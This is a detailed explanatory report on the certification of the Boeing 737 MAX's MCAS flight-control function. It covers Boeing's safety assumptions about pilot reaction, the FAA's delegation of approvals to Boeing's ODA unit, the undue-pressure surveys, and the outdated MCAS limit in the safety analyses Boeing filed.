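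The exchange five days later, about a pilot who fights MCAS and ends up badly out of trim, concerned repeated activation. At the review meeting on 22 June, the participants also considered a false high reading. According to the notes, they decided that other systems, such as the stick shaker, would also react to the failure, and that "MCAS is small in comparison." They saw no need to redesign MCAS or make further test flights. They correctly predicted that a bad vane would set off several warnings at once, but took this as a reason to worry less about MCAS. The NTSB later concluded that the warnings made it harder for a crew to work out what to do.

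Boeing's view was that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one. The only record it cited to the FAA for this view in December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, was the e-mail summarising the June 2016 meeting. Boeing acknowledged that the reasoning was not in the formal certification documents.

The Inspector General found that a separate Boeing analysis had identified the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially catastrophic but accepted the risk as extremely remote, The Columbian reports. Boeing treated the analysis as an internal document. It appears to be the study of single and multiple failures that the Joint Authorities Technical Review examined, and the panel's account explains how Boeing could have reached both ratings. Boeing's engineers had looked only at the worst combination, in which one vane stops working and the other gives a false reading. They already considered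 that catastrophic, so they did not update the study after adding MCAS. They never separately analyzed the more likely case, in which one vane gives a false reading and the other works, which caused both crashes.

Boeing did little new analysis after the March 2016 redesign. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a motion simulator and left its classification unchanged. The panel found no documented risk or safety analysis of the software done after Boeing added the low-speed settings. Boeing regarded high-speed flight as the critical case and concluded that the change did not require a revised safety assessment.

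### Boeing's reasons

Boeing's engineers did not think of MCAS as new, partly because a version was already in use on the KC-46 tanker. They took their main assumptions from FAA rules and guidance, and applied them to flight controls on all Boeing models. One rule lets a manufacturer assume that the pilot will counter a failure at first, provided this takes no exceptional skill or strength. The FAA's flight-test guide includes the assumption that a pilot will "take immediate action" to relieve a heavy column by trimming. Boeing told the NTSB that, on that basis, a crew could recognise the stabilizer's movement from the trim wheel, the column or the flight path, and return to level flight with the column alone or with trim.

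Boeing told the House committee in writing that its experts and pilots had discussed a faulty vane causing repeated activations and had concluded that crews could manage it with "well-understood piloting techniques and procedures". The FAA reviewed MCAS after the Lion Air crash and, in a draft it never completed, found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no breaches of the rules.

The NTSB agreed that Boeing's assumptions were consistent with the rules and guidance it cited. But the guidance lets a manufacturer assume that pilots will respond correctly partly because the manufacturer has shown that its controls and warnings minimize crew errors. The regulations also require its analysis to consider the warnings a crew would receive. Boeing had left out the stick shaker and the instrument alerts, so it had not tested its assumption under the conditions a real crew would face.

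Boeing had also departed from its own instructions for safe design, which told engineers to try to eliminate a hazard, or to add protective features or warnings, before relying on the pilot. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that with MCAS they had made the pilot the main protection from the start. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's airliner division, told the House committee in October 2019 that when the crews did not trim out the MCAS movement "as we assumed" they would, the movement put the aircraft into a dive from which they could not recover.

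## How does the FAA let a manufacturer approve its own work?

Boeing employees approved most of the documents showing that the 737 MAX met the FAA's rules, signing on the agency's behalf as US law permits. The FAA chooses which documents to check itself and can change its choice during a project. On the MAX, it delegated about a third of the certification plans to Boeing early on and nearly nine in ten by November 2016.

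### From appointed engineers to company units

Federal law, 49 U.S.C. 44702(d), lets the FAA authorise a qualified private person to carry out the examinations, tests and inspections that a certificate requires, and to handle other matters related to issuing it. The agency has done this for more than fifty years. A manufacturer must show that its design meets the rules, and the FAA must find that it does. A delegate makes that finding in the FAA's place, but the FAA remains responsible for the certificate.

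Before the present system, the FAA relied on designated engineering representatives, whom it appointed individually. Some worked for a manufacturer, and others were consultants who could take any client. Each dealt regularly with an FAA contact who supervised the work.

In October 2005 the FAA issued the rule that created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which was in full effect four years later. Industry had lobbied hard for it, according to The New York Times' *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis* (2019). Under the rule, the FAA authorises a whole organisation, and a unit of that organisation's employees makes the approvals. The rule merged several older schemes, opened them to more companies and let companies take on more tasks. The FAA expected many designated engineers at large manufacturers to join the new units and give up their individual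 appointments.

A company with a long record as a delegated organisation could also choose its unit members with little FAA involvement. Boeing, whose ODA dates from 2009, had such a record. It appoints and manages its unit's roughly 1,500 members itself. During the MAX programme, the unit's lead administrator was Elizabeth Pasztor, the Boeing vice president in charge of safety, security and compliance for the airliner division.

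A former Boeing safety engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that under the old one, designated engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check was gone. The old check worked slowly. In one case described by the House Transportation Committee, the FAA became concerned about a designated engineer's work in 1997, but his appointment did not end until January 2001. The agency seldom removes anyone. Still, a designated engineer had a personal appointment to protect and knew whom to call at the FAA, and the 2005 rule weakened both ties.

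In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on problems in certification. The FAA set up a committee chaired by Ali Bahrami, who then ran the FAA directorate responsible for airliners, and Christine Thompson, who advised on Boeing's ODA. On the committee's recommendations, the FAA began to improve and enlarge the ODA system. The Transportation Department's Inspector General had already warned, in November 2011, that the FAA had not properly trained its engineers for their enforcement duties under the system.

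### One document's route to approval

When Boeing changes a system on an airliner, its engineers first write a certification plan describing how they will show that the system meets the rules, which documents they will produce, and who will approve each one. The FAA can review and accept the plan or leave that to Boeing's unit.

The engineers then do the tests and analyses and write the documents, such as a system safety assessment. A unit member who specialises in the subject reviews each document. If the FAA has delegated the item, the unit member's approval counts as the FAA's finding, and no FAA engineer has to read the document. If the FAA has retained the item, Boeing's unit can only recommend approval, and the FAA's Boeing oversight office (the BASOO) decides.

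In 2019, a revised safety assessment for another Boeing airliner, the 787, went through most of these steps. More than half of the 787's structure is carbon-fibre composite, which conducts electricity poorly, so Boeing had put copper foil on part of the wing to spread the current from a lightning strike and keep it from igniting the fuel inside. In late 2018 Boeing decided that the foil was unnecessary and stopped fitting it. The House committee estimated that Boeing built about 40 sets of wings without foil before it had the FAA's approval. Boeing then sent the BASOO the revised assessment of the wing's lightning protection, with a recommendation to approve it.

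The BASOO rejected the assessment on 22 February 2019 because its specialists thought removing the foil made a fuel tank fire more likely. Boeing appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision. In June an FAA employee formally objected that managers were now delegating the safety assessment to Boeing because the FAA could not "support the airplane delivery schedule".

The House committee heard about this case partly from FAA staff who had lost the argument, and one of them thought Boeing had built the wings early to put pressure on the agency. Bahrami, by then the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee that a manufacturer may build whatever it likes at its own financial risk, as long as it delivers only aircraft the FAA has approved. Boeing delivered none of these aircraft before the FAA approved the change. But the case shows that FAA managers can delegate an item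 their own engineers wanted to keep, even late in a project.

The FAA's stated policy is to delegate designs that are well understood or carry little risk, and to stay directly involved in those that are new or critical to safety. It depends heavily on the manufacturer to learn which designs are new. According to the Department of Transportation's Special Committee, what Boeing told the FAA early in the MAX project determined which parts the agency chose to oversee directly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review could not work out how anyone decided which items to present to the FAA's Boeing Aviation Safety Oversight Office (BASOO). It noted that aviation authorities elsewhere publish criteria for this, such as how critical or novel an item is and what past experience suggests.

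### From 28 plans to 79

Three inquiries counted how many of the MAX's certification plans the FAA delegated, and their figures for the early stage differ.

| Who counted | Stage of the project | Plans in total | Delegated to Boeing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Transportation OIG | Late 2013 | 87 | 28 | 32% |
| Department of Transportation's Special Committee | Initial decision | 93 | 35 | 38% |
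| Joint Authorities Technical Review | Initial decision | Not given | Not given | About 40% |
| Department of Transportation OIG | November 2016 | 91 | 79 | 87% |

The international panel's "approximately 40%" is probably the Special Committee's 35 plans out of 93, rounded up. The Inspector General's lower figure seems to come from a different date. Boeing added, merged and dropped plans during the project, which would explain why the total varies between 87 and 93. None of the inquiries reconciles its count with the others, but the differences are small compared with the later drop in the number of plans the FAA kept for itself, from 59 in late 2013 to 12 in November 2016.

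The Special Committee says the FAA delegated more of the work as it grew surer of the design, the risk analyses and Boeing's ability to manage the work. The New York Times reported that in 2016 FAA managers let Boeing approve a batch of safety assessments, including the one covering MCAS, because they thought the risks were low. Confidence is a good reason to delegate approval of a design that has stopped changing, but Boeing was still redesigning MCAS that spring, after the MAX's first flight in January.

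The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggests another reason, a shortage of staff. It recommended that the FAA employ enough experienced engineers so that staffing would not limit its decisions to retain work. The two explanations are compatible, since an overstretched manager has a reason to see an item as low-risk. The Special Committee was less likely to hear about staffing pressure as a motive, because it described its approach as collaborative and said that its task was not to find fault.

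A high rate of delegation was not unusual. Four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, according to FAA data, and an agency official told The New York Times that Boeing's share that year was 96 percent. These are shares of individual activities, whereas the Inspector General counted plans. The international panel found it more unusual that the FAA had let Boeing accept certification plans. The panel had not examined every other manufacturer's ODA, but the practice did not appear to be common. A plan settles what evidence will be enough and who will judge it, so an agency that lets the manufacturer accept the plan loses its best early chance to ask for more evidence.

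### Two jobs for one office

The BASOO's engineers decide on the items the FAA has retained and supervise the Boeing unit that decides on the rest. The office had 24 engineers, only six of them senior, to supervise about 1,500 unit members, or about one engineer for every 60. The Inspector General counted 42 people on the office's whole staff, and later 47, which is close to the international panel's count.

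With a fixed number of engineers, the more time the FAA spends reviewing the safety assessments it retains, the less it has to check how Boeing's unit handled the delegated ones. If the FAA delegates an assessment to save time, the unit has more work that someone needs to check. In 2015 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no thorough method for deciding how many people it needed to oversee ODAs, and that its inspectors often reported minor matters such as paperwork errors. Two years later, three unions that represented FAA staff wrote that the BASOO concentrated on meeting Boeing's certification needs and put few resources into oversight. The unions had an interest in more hiring, but the Inspector General's audit of February 2021 also found that the engineers were still struggling to balance the two jobs and that the FAA had yet to adopt risk-based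 oversight. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight* (Gates, 2021) quotes the auditors as blaming a culture "driven by the demand to meet certification schedules".

The office was short of experience as well as time. According to The New York Times, two engineers with about 50 years' combined experience left midway through the MAX's development, frustrated with work they saw as mostly paper-pushing. One of their replacements knew little about flight controls, and the other was a new recruit who had finished a master's degree three years before. Former colleagues thought neither was equipped to spot problems in a system as complex as MCAS.

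### The route to the FAA

Boeing's procedures made it difficult for unit members to alert the overstretched BASOO to problems they noticed. A member with a question had to try to settle it inside the company before going to the FAA, and had to report any contact with the agency. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that unit members could approach the BASOO directly only to clarify technical points about a method of compliance that the FAA had already documented. Other matters went through Boeing's managers and a group of advisers.

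Boeing's designated engineers used to send FAA specialists many questions, and the 2005 rule was partly a sensible attempt to reduce the number. But screening out routine questions also screens out unusual concerns that no rule yet covers. The panel concluded that the layers prevented the free communication of concerns, and it recommended that unit members be able to speak to FAA engineers "without fear of punitive action or process violation".

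Unit members also had no general duty to report their concerns to the FAA. The House committee found that the member who had asked about single sensor failures in December 2015 did not raise the issue with the FAA, and that the several members who knew of the ten-second simulator result did not report it.

The committee's other example is an alert meant to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed. By 2017 Boeing knew that the alert did not work on most MAX aircraft, but it kept delivering aircraft with the fault, and a unit member who knew about the fault did not tell the FAA. The alert was not classed as critical to safety, but it was part of the approved design, so every aircraft without a working one did not conform to its type certificate. Because the fault bore directly on compliance, failing to report it is harder to excuse than failing to report a doubt about a design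 that seemed to meet the rules.

Some unit members worried that the FAA might not understand the documents it received. In February 2016 one complained by e-mail that some Boeing groups described their testing and certification plans in great detail, while others gave none. As a result, the member wrote, "there is no confidence that the FAA is understanding what they are accepting". The member called this a crisis in confidence that also affected Boeing's side, since unit members could not be sure they were right to agree to changes made late in the test programme.

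### Pressure on unit members

Boeing pays the unit's members, and they report to Boeing managers. The FAA calls it undue pressure when a manager tries to influence the decisions members make on the agency's behalf.

Boeing surveyed its unit members about undue pressure in November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39 percent said they had encountered potential undue pressure, and 80 percent of that group had encountered it more than once. Of all respondents, 29 percent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents blamed heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion over their two roles, since many of them also served as Boeing's technical experts.

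That comes to about 200 people who had felt pressure, about 160 of them repeatedly. Roughly two-thirds of the unit did not answer, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Even if nobody else in the unit had ever felt pressured, the 200 would make up about 13 percent of its 1,500 members. The questions covered the whole unit, not just the MAX, so the results cannot establish that anyone pressured the members who handled MCAS.

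Boeing's leaders played down the survey. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, told the House committee in October 2019 that 97 percent of respondents understood how to report undue pressure. That figure does not show whether they were afraid to report it. Muilenburg accepted that the company faced competitive pressure every day but said it never took priority over safety. John Hamilton, the chief engineer of the airliner division, said that Boeing regularly trained managers in how to treat unit members and that the FAA had audited its follow-up and agreed with it. Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, the two leaders of the MAX programme, knew of the survey and did not think undue pressure was a significant problem.

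In December 2015 the FAA settled 13 enforcement cases with Boeing, most of them about known problems that the company had been slow to correct, such as misshapen fasteners and tools left inside aircraft. Boeing paid $12 million and risked up to $24 million more if it broke the terms over the next five years. The FAA also required a clause stating that the holders of the top two posts in Boeing's ODA "will not advocate" for the company, which suggests that they had not been acting only for the FAA.

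In November 2018 the FAA opened a formal compliance action over undue pressure on unit members, which coincidentally came shortly after the Lion Air crash. Boeing asked for three extensions before it replied, and the FAA did not accept the reply. The agency sent further letters of investigation in June 2019 and March 2020, and it also rejected Boeing's answer to the June 2019 letter. Gates reports that the Inspector General's 2021 audit cites documented cases in which Boeing managers pushed for a finding of compliance without leaving time for a proper review. The Inspector General concluded that the structure of Boeing's ODA did not make its staff independent enough, and recommended that the FAA look at the conflict of interest when the same engineers finalise a design and assess it for the agency. Boeing said it had already made meaningful improvements to safety and quality.

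FAA employees reported pressure too. Between October 2019 and February 2020 the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research contractor, surveyed all 7,147 people in the agency's aviation safety organisation, and 1,814 replied. Of these, 43 percent said that the FAA did not delegate certification work appropriately, as did 54 percent of those in the service that certifies aircraft. In that service, 56 percent thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. But 71 percent of all respondents said that their immediate manager supported safety, and 69 percent were comfortable raising safety concerns. Only a quarter of the staff answered, while the MAX was grounded and the agency was under attack, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The gap between the two sets of answers is more informative, because it suggests that staff saw the problem higher up, among the managers who can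 overrule an engineer or delegate an item.

### Why regulators delegate

Most aviation authorities delegate certification work to manufacturers, because a manufacturer's engineers know its products better than any outside inspector can. Without delegation, an authority would have to hire equivalent specialists in every field, from software to composite structures, or approve aircraft far more slowly.

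The FAA's workload is large. The Special Committee lists more than 4,000 supplemental type certificates, which cover modifications to existing aircraft, and more than 10,000 approvals of replacement parts between 2013 and 2017. The FAA says that its staff spent 110,000 hours on the MAX, equal to about eleven people working full time for five years, and flew or supported 297 test flights. By delegating routine items, the agency can in principle spend its staff's time on the few that could bring an aircraft down.

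Defenders of the system also point to its safety record. The Special Committee gives the death rate on US airlines as 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 and 0.6 in 2019. The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because 1996 was an exceptionally bad year, in which the ValuJet and TWA 800 crashes alone killed 340 people. The committee itself attributes much of the improvement since then to better training, technology and procedures. The US figures also leave out both MAX crashes because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft, although the FAA had certified the design. The record is good evidence that decades of delegation are compatible with very safe flying, but it is poorer evidence for the 2005 version of the system, since many of the aircraft in service were approved under the older arrangements.

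The Joint Authorities Technical Review, whose members came largely from authorities that also delegate certification work, said that delegating a high proportion of the work need not compromise safety if the regulator is sufficiently engaged and supervises it. The review did not object to the amount of delegation on the MAX in itself, but it judged that the FAA had met neither condition for MCAS, because the agency knew too little about the function to assess independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate.

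Few critics of the system have called for abolishing it. Congress later ordered an expert review of how manufacturers use ODAs, and the panel directed 44 of its 53 recommendations to Boeing. The FAA agreed with all of them in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) and kept the programme.

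## What did Boeing's filings tell the FAA about MCAS?

Boeing's filings named MCAS, but their safety analyses described a weaker version that Boeing had replaced in March 2016. Boeing had introduced MCAS to the FAA as an addition to the speed trim system, and it did not revise the analyses when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA had initially kept the authority to approve those analyses, but it delegated that authority to Boeing in December 2016 and January 2017, shortly before certifying the aircraft.

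### An addition to speed trim

Boeing briefed the FAA on MCAS early in the MAX project. The Inspector General found that Boeing gave little detail and presented MCAS as a change to speed trim that would operate only in limited conditions. The FAA's engineers therefore did not give it special attention or discuss it with Boeing in depth. Boeing's description of the conditions was fair at the time, because the original MCAS operated only in steep, high-load manoeuvres that airliners seldom fly.

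Boeing chose the wording deliberately. The House Transportation Committee obtained an entry that a group of MAX employees opened on 21 May 2013 in Boeing's compliance-tracking database. They described the problem as "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost", since a new name meant new manuals, training and maintenance instructions. They proposed looking into dropping the name MCAS and covering the function under "revised speed trim".

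An e-mail of 7 June summarised the group's decision and gave another reason for it. If Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function, there might be "greater certification and training impact". The group would use the name MCAS only inside the company and describe the function to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. It also agreed to make an upcoming presentation to the European regulator, EASA, match that description.

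The group took the plan to a unit member in Boeing's autoflight group, who agreed to it. Unit members act for the FAA, and the plan was partly intended to spare Boeing certification work. But the question was whether Boeing could acceptably call MCAS part of speed trim, and technically it could. The committee itself accepts that the label was accurate.

The label did not make clear what MCAS was for. Speed trim adjusts the aircraft's balance as its speed changes, while MCAS used the stabilizer to make the control column feel heavier. The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this a new use of a control surface that the regulations had never accounted for.

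Boeing reads the 2013 record differently. In a letter to the committee on 3 September 2020, a company lawyer wrote that the team had considered dropping the name MCAS but recommended keeping it, and that the manager had agreed and closed the item. The lawyer added that Boeing employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and airlines about MCAS by name over many years, and had called it "new". The committee replied that the letter omitted the other half of the recommendation, on how to describe MCAS externally.

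Both accounts fit the record. The group kept the name, and the committee acknowledges that some of the information Boeing gave the FAA described MCAS as new. But the e-mail gives the group's motive for the speed trim description, and Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, was still calling MCAS an extension of speed trim in his answers to the committee after both crashes.

The record is weak evidence of a plan to hide MCAS's strength, because no senior managers attended the meeting and it took place almost three years before anyone raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The meeting's effect was probably more indirect, since an FAA engineer who had learned that MCAS was a modest addition to a familiar system had little reason to ask later whether it had changed.

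Boeing also combined the cockpit failure warnings for MCAS and speed trim. A November 2012 design memo included a light to show that MCAS had failed. John Hamilton, Boeing's chief airliner engineer, testified that Boeing deleted it because the existing speed trim failure light would do the same job. The separate light would have come on when MCAS did not work, so it would not have warned a crew of a false activation, but it would have shown the name MCAS to everyone who flew or evaluated the aircraft. Boeing employees were still discussing how to alert crews in May 2014, when an e-mail rated an MCAS failure as minor with an alert and major without one. The e-mail suggested using the speed trim light but noted that speed trim was "not all that reliable".

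### Two certification plans

Boeing formally described MCAS in documents it filed under two certification plans for flight controls. NTSB specialists traced what happened to these documents in a report annexed to the Indonesian accident report, and the House committee quotes their findings.

Plan 13471 covered the elevators and the stabilizer, and Boeing proposed that its own unit, the ODA, make all the findings of compliance under it. On 14 April 2015 the FAA agreed to delegate several items, but kept the approval of the stabilizer's system description and safety analysis, the document in the plan that dealt with MCAS. Boeing submitted revision F of that document in November 2016. In December the FAA marked it as accepted and added a note delegating its approval to the ODA.

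Plan 13474 covered the autopilot, the autothrottle and the flight control computer, which ran the MCAS software. Three documents under this plan dealt directly with MCAS, including the safety analysis of the flight control system. The FAA also kept the authority to approve this analysis until Boeing submitted revision K in January 2017. The agency stamped revision K "rejected" because some of the information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing. Someone at the FAA had evidently read the document closely enough to find mistakes, but Boeing's unit members would decide whether their colleagues had fixed them. The FAA certified the MAX on 8 March.

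Although the FAA retained the two analyses, Insurance Journal reports that the agency's certification engineers first reviewed MCAS in detail after the Lion Air crash. Some of them told the Inspector General that they had not had a full picture of how it worked until then.

The documents also arrived late. Boeing submitted its preliminary safety assessment and its summary of the hazards only when the FAA was ready to authorise its own certification flight tests, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review judged much too late for the agency to influence the design. The formal risk assessment followed a few months before certification. FAA managers told the Inspector General that manufacturers often finish safety assessments near the end of a project, according to The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*. If that is normal practice,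 it puts the FAA's engineers in a poor position, because a serious objection at that stage means asking a manufacturer to redesign an aircraft that is already flying.

### The limit in the safety analysis

Two official findings support the Seattle Times's report that the safety analysis gave the old limit of 0.6 degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review compared the safety analysis with successive revisions of Boeing's requirements for the MCAS software. Revision C contained only high-speed settings. Boeing added the low-speed settings in revision D, during its flight tests, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The panel found that Boeing had not updated the safety analysis beyond revision C. The new edition of the stabilizer analysis that Boeing submitted in November 2016, eight months after the redesign, therefore still described the old, high-speed version of MCAS.

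The revision letters the panel cites appear to match those on Boeing's coordination sheets. Revision B of those sheets still gave the 0.6-degree limit, and revision D, issued on the day of the redesign, gave 2.5 degrees. If the letters do match, a safety analysis that stopped at revision C most likely contained the 0.6-degree figure.

The Inspector General reached a similar conclusion from the FAA's side, writing that Boeing "did not submit certification documents to FAA detailing the change" (quoted in American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*).

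The panel also concluded that FAA staff could not have learned MCAS's "limits of authority" from the filings. One document did state a limit, but it was less than a quarter of the real one and covered only a single activation, so readers could not tell from it how far MCAS could move the stabilizer in total.

The filed figure also made the effect of a false MCAS activation seem much less dependent on how quickly the pilot reacted. With that figure, the activation would end in about two seconds, before the four seconds Boeing assumed a pilot would take to respond, so a slower response would not let the stabilizer move any further. With the real limit, the stabilizer would still be moving after four seconds and would continue for another five if the pilot had not responded, so the pilot's reaction time would determine how far out of trim the aircraft went.

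Boeing's flight tests might also have reassured a reviewer who had the 0.6 figure. Boeing had demonstrated flight with the stabilizer 0.6 units out of trim, which seemed to cover a full MCAS activation under the filed limit but fell far short of covering one of 2.5 degrees.

Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA and foreign regulators "on numerous occasions" that MCAS's parameters had changed and that it now operated at low speeds. It added that FAA staff had observed the expanded version in flight tests. The committee accepts that some communications mentioned the new operating range. But Boeing's statement covers briefings, messages and test flights. In it, Boeing does not mention the 2.5-degree figure or claim that the safety analyses contained it.

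### What Boeing did not file or update

The out-of-date safety analyses were only part of the difference between Boeing's records and the FAA's. The table lists other documents from which an FAA engineer could have learned more about MCAS.

| Document | What it could have shown the FAA | What Boeing did |
|---|---|---|
| Certification plans | That MCAS now operated at low speed and helped the aircraft meet the stall rules | Filed them, but did not add this |
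| Preliminary safety assessment | The same | Filed it, but did not add this |
| Hazard assessment | The assumptions behind the "major" and "hazardous" ratings | Filed a summary |
| Coordination sheets | The 2.5-degree limit, and the simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to react | Kept them as internal documents |
| Study of single and multiple failures | That Boeing considered one combination of vane failures catastrophic | Kept it as an internal document |
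| Aircraft-level safety assessment | How failures in one system affect the rest of the aircraft | Left it out of the certification plan |

Boeing revised its hazard assessment after the redesign but did not send the revised version to the FAA. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment that gave the class of each failure, while the reasoning stayed in the coordination sheets. According to Gates, reporting on the Inspector General's 2021 audit, the safety assessment that Boeing submitted left out key assumptions about how pilots would react. An FAA engineer could read that a false activation was "major" without learning that the rating depended on a pilot responding within about four seconds.

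Because Boeing recorded these assumptions in coordination sheets, its own engineers could lose sight of them as easily as the FAA could. The company had a database for managing requirements but recorded the assumptions separately, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no obvious procedure for checking that the assumptions still held as the design changed.

People told the panel that Boeing and the certification authorities had agreed to leave the aircraft-level assessment out of the plan. The panel could find no record of that agreement, except that the FAA had accepted the plan without the assessment.

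Boeing also made no filing on MCAS under 14 CFR 25.1302, which requires a manufacturer to show that trained flight crews can safely perform the tasks that go with the equipment they use. The MAX's type certificate data sheet listed the rule as applying to the whole aircraft, but Boeing did not identify MCAS as subject to it, so nobody assessed MCAS for compliance. No one designed a human-factors test of MCAS either.

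### Pieces of a description

An engineer who read everything Boeing filed would still have struggled to put together a description of MCAS. Because the MAX was a derivative aircraft, many of its certification documents were revisions of 737 NG documents, and Boeing added new information about MCAS wherever the older text covered the part concerned. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that MCAS's logic, architecture and connections to other systems were described across several documents, none of which clearly explained its purpose and how it worked.

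One of these documents is Boeing's *Stabilizer Trim System* (2022), which the FAA posted online. It covers the MAX's changes to the stabilizer in Appendix G, and its introduction concludes that the changes comply with all applicable American and European requirements. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* lists a separate safety analysis for the elevator controls.

This division made it hard to see the most important question about MCAS, which was whether it could move the stabilizer so far that a pilot could not hold the nose up. To answer it, a reviewer had to know when the flight computer would command a movement, whether it would repeat the command, how far the stabilizer could travel, and how much of that the elevators could counteract. Separate analyses covered the flight computer, the stabilizer and the elevators, and different specialists could each find their own part satisfactory.

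The panel did not suggest that Boeing had scattered the information on purpose. Revising older documents is the natural way to certify a derivative aircraft. It saves work for both the manufacturer and the FAA when the changes are small and separate, but it works badly for a new function that involves several existing systems. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's Boeing oversight office reviewed the same filings and concluded that an independent reviewer could not have assessed the safety analysis by itself, or understood from it how MCAS worked with other systems.

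### Eighty-eight issue papers

The FAA could bring such scattered material together in an issue paper. The agency opens one when a certification question needs special attention, and in it the FAA and the manufacturer set out their positions and settle how the design will meet the rules. The FAA must close every issue paper before it certifies the aircraft. It wrote 88 for the MAX, including eight on avionics systems, four on flight control systems and two on software, but none dealt with MCAS.

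The dispute over the MAX's rudder cables shows what an issue paper can do. Fragments from a bursting engine could cut the cables, and in 2016 the FAA used an issue paper to offer Boeing a way to comply with the rule on such damage without changing the design. At least six FAA specialists refused to sign it. Their refusal led to a formal safety review, and in January 2017 a panel of experts found that the proposal fell short of the rules. FAA managers still accepted Boeing's design, against the advice of at least 18 agency officials. Although the specialists lost, the issue paper had brought them into a single debate and put their objections on record, a kind of attention that MCAS never received.

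The FAA can open an issue paper only after someone raises a question, and neither Boeing nor the FAA saw a question to raise about MCAS. Boeing's engineers regarded the system as familiar from the KC-46 tanker. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the MAX's version differed enough from the tanker's, in what it did and how Boeing had built it, that the company should have pointed it out to the FAA's technical staff.

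Gates, reporting on the 2021 audit, writes that the FAA did not focus on MCAS because Boeing did not list it among the MAX's significant changes. Boeing's description of MCAS as an addition to speed trim probably mattered most, because it encouraged FAA staff to treat MCAS as a variation on a function they had already approved.

The panel believed that FAA technical staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have required an issue paper, because the function used the stabilizer in a new way. It also believed that the paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevators. The panel made these judgements after two crashes, when it knew what to look for. Both also depend on the FAA's staff having details that Boeing's filings did not contain.

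The panel also concluded that Boeing's method for showing that its systems were safe enough should have led to a formal agreement, perhaps in another issue paper. Boeing used parts of several FAA guidance documents without following any of them in full, and no certification document that the panel reviewed recorded which parts applied. One of those parts was the 1-in-1,000 probability from the flight-test guide. If the FAA had asked for a written agreement on the method, its engineers could have asked then whether that figure belonged in a safety calculation.

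Some of the issue papers that the FAA did write show signs of haste. The panel found spelling and grammar mistakes, and in one paper Boeing's position and the FAA's reply used the same two abbreviations with different meanings.

### What Boeing had to submit

Boeing had no clear duty to file every document in the table. A manufacturer must show that its design meets the rules, and does so mainly through the documents listed in its certification plans. Boeing's plans, which the FAA had accepted, did not require the coordination sheets, the study of single and multiple failures or the aircraft-level assessment. No specific rule required Boeing to pass on its engineers' doubts about a design to the FAA.

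EASA had recommended in a certification review item (the European counterpart of an issue paper) that Boeing submit the failure study to show how the aircraft's systems worked together. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said it would also have expected Boeing to give the FAA the study. The study would not have described what happened on the accident flights, but regulators could have seen from it that Boeing had not analysed a single false reading separately.

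Boeing's failure to update the documents it did file is harder to defend. House committee staff asked Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, whose job it would have been to tell the FAA about a change to MCAS. He replied that the certification plans "would have to be updated". The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the plans to reflect the low-speed version of MCAS.

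Boeing left the safety analysis unchanged because it judged high-speed flight to be the critical case. That would be a good reason if the low-speed settings could not make a failure worse. The FAA needed to check that, but its certification engineers could not question Boeing's judgement about a change that the file did not mention.

The DOT Inspector General's February 2021 report, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, nevertheless found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. It attributed "a significant misunderstanding" of MCAS to limitations in the FAA's guidance and procedures. The FAA's draft review after the Lion Air crash, dated 8 February 2019, also found no breaches of the rules.

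The House committee took the draft as proof that the rules were inadequate, since a manufacturer could comply with them and still leave the FAA without critical and current records. The committee may well be right, but the draft is not the best evidence for this, because the FAA's Boeing oversight office wrote it and was judging a file it had handled itself.

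## Who at the FAA knew that MCAS had been strengthened, and when?

FAA flight-test staff knew in the summer of 2016 that Boeing had strengthened MCAS. The engineers who reviewed its safety analysis did not learn this until after the Lion Air crash in October 2018. Little evidence suggests that anyone at the agency understood before the crash that repeated false activations could drive the stabilizer to the end of its travel. The FAA learned that MCAS could activate repeatedly within nine days of the crash, but it let the MAX fly for another four months while Boeing worked on new software.

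### Office by office

The table shows what each group knew before the Lion Air crash.

| Group | Knew that MCAS existed | Knew that Boeing had strengthened it | Understood that false activations could add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-test pilots and engineers | Yes | Yes, by summer 2016 | No sign of it |
| Engineers reviewing the safety analyses | Yes | No | No |
| Aircraft Evaluation Group (pilot training) | Yes | No | No sign of it |

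Most of this comes from the Transportation Department's Inspector General, whose staff questioned FAA officials.

The Inspector General found that flight-test staff knew of "the change", but accounts of his report differ on what the change was. The Los Angeles Times and AIN (2020) describe it as an increase in MCAS's power to push the nose down. Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020) says flight-test workers knew that MCAS had "increased range". Boeing made both changes in the same redesign, extending MCAS to low speeds and raising its limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A pilot could easily have heard about the extension to low speeds without hearing the new limit. The finding therefore shows that flight-test staff knew MCAS did more than before, but not that any of them knew the 2.5-degree figure.

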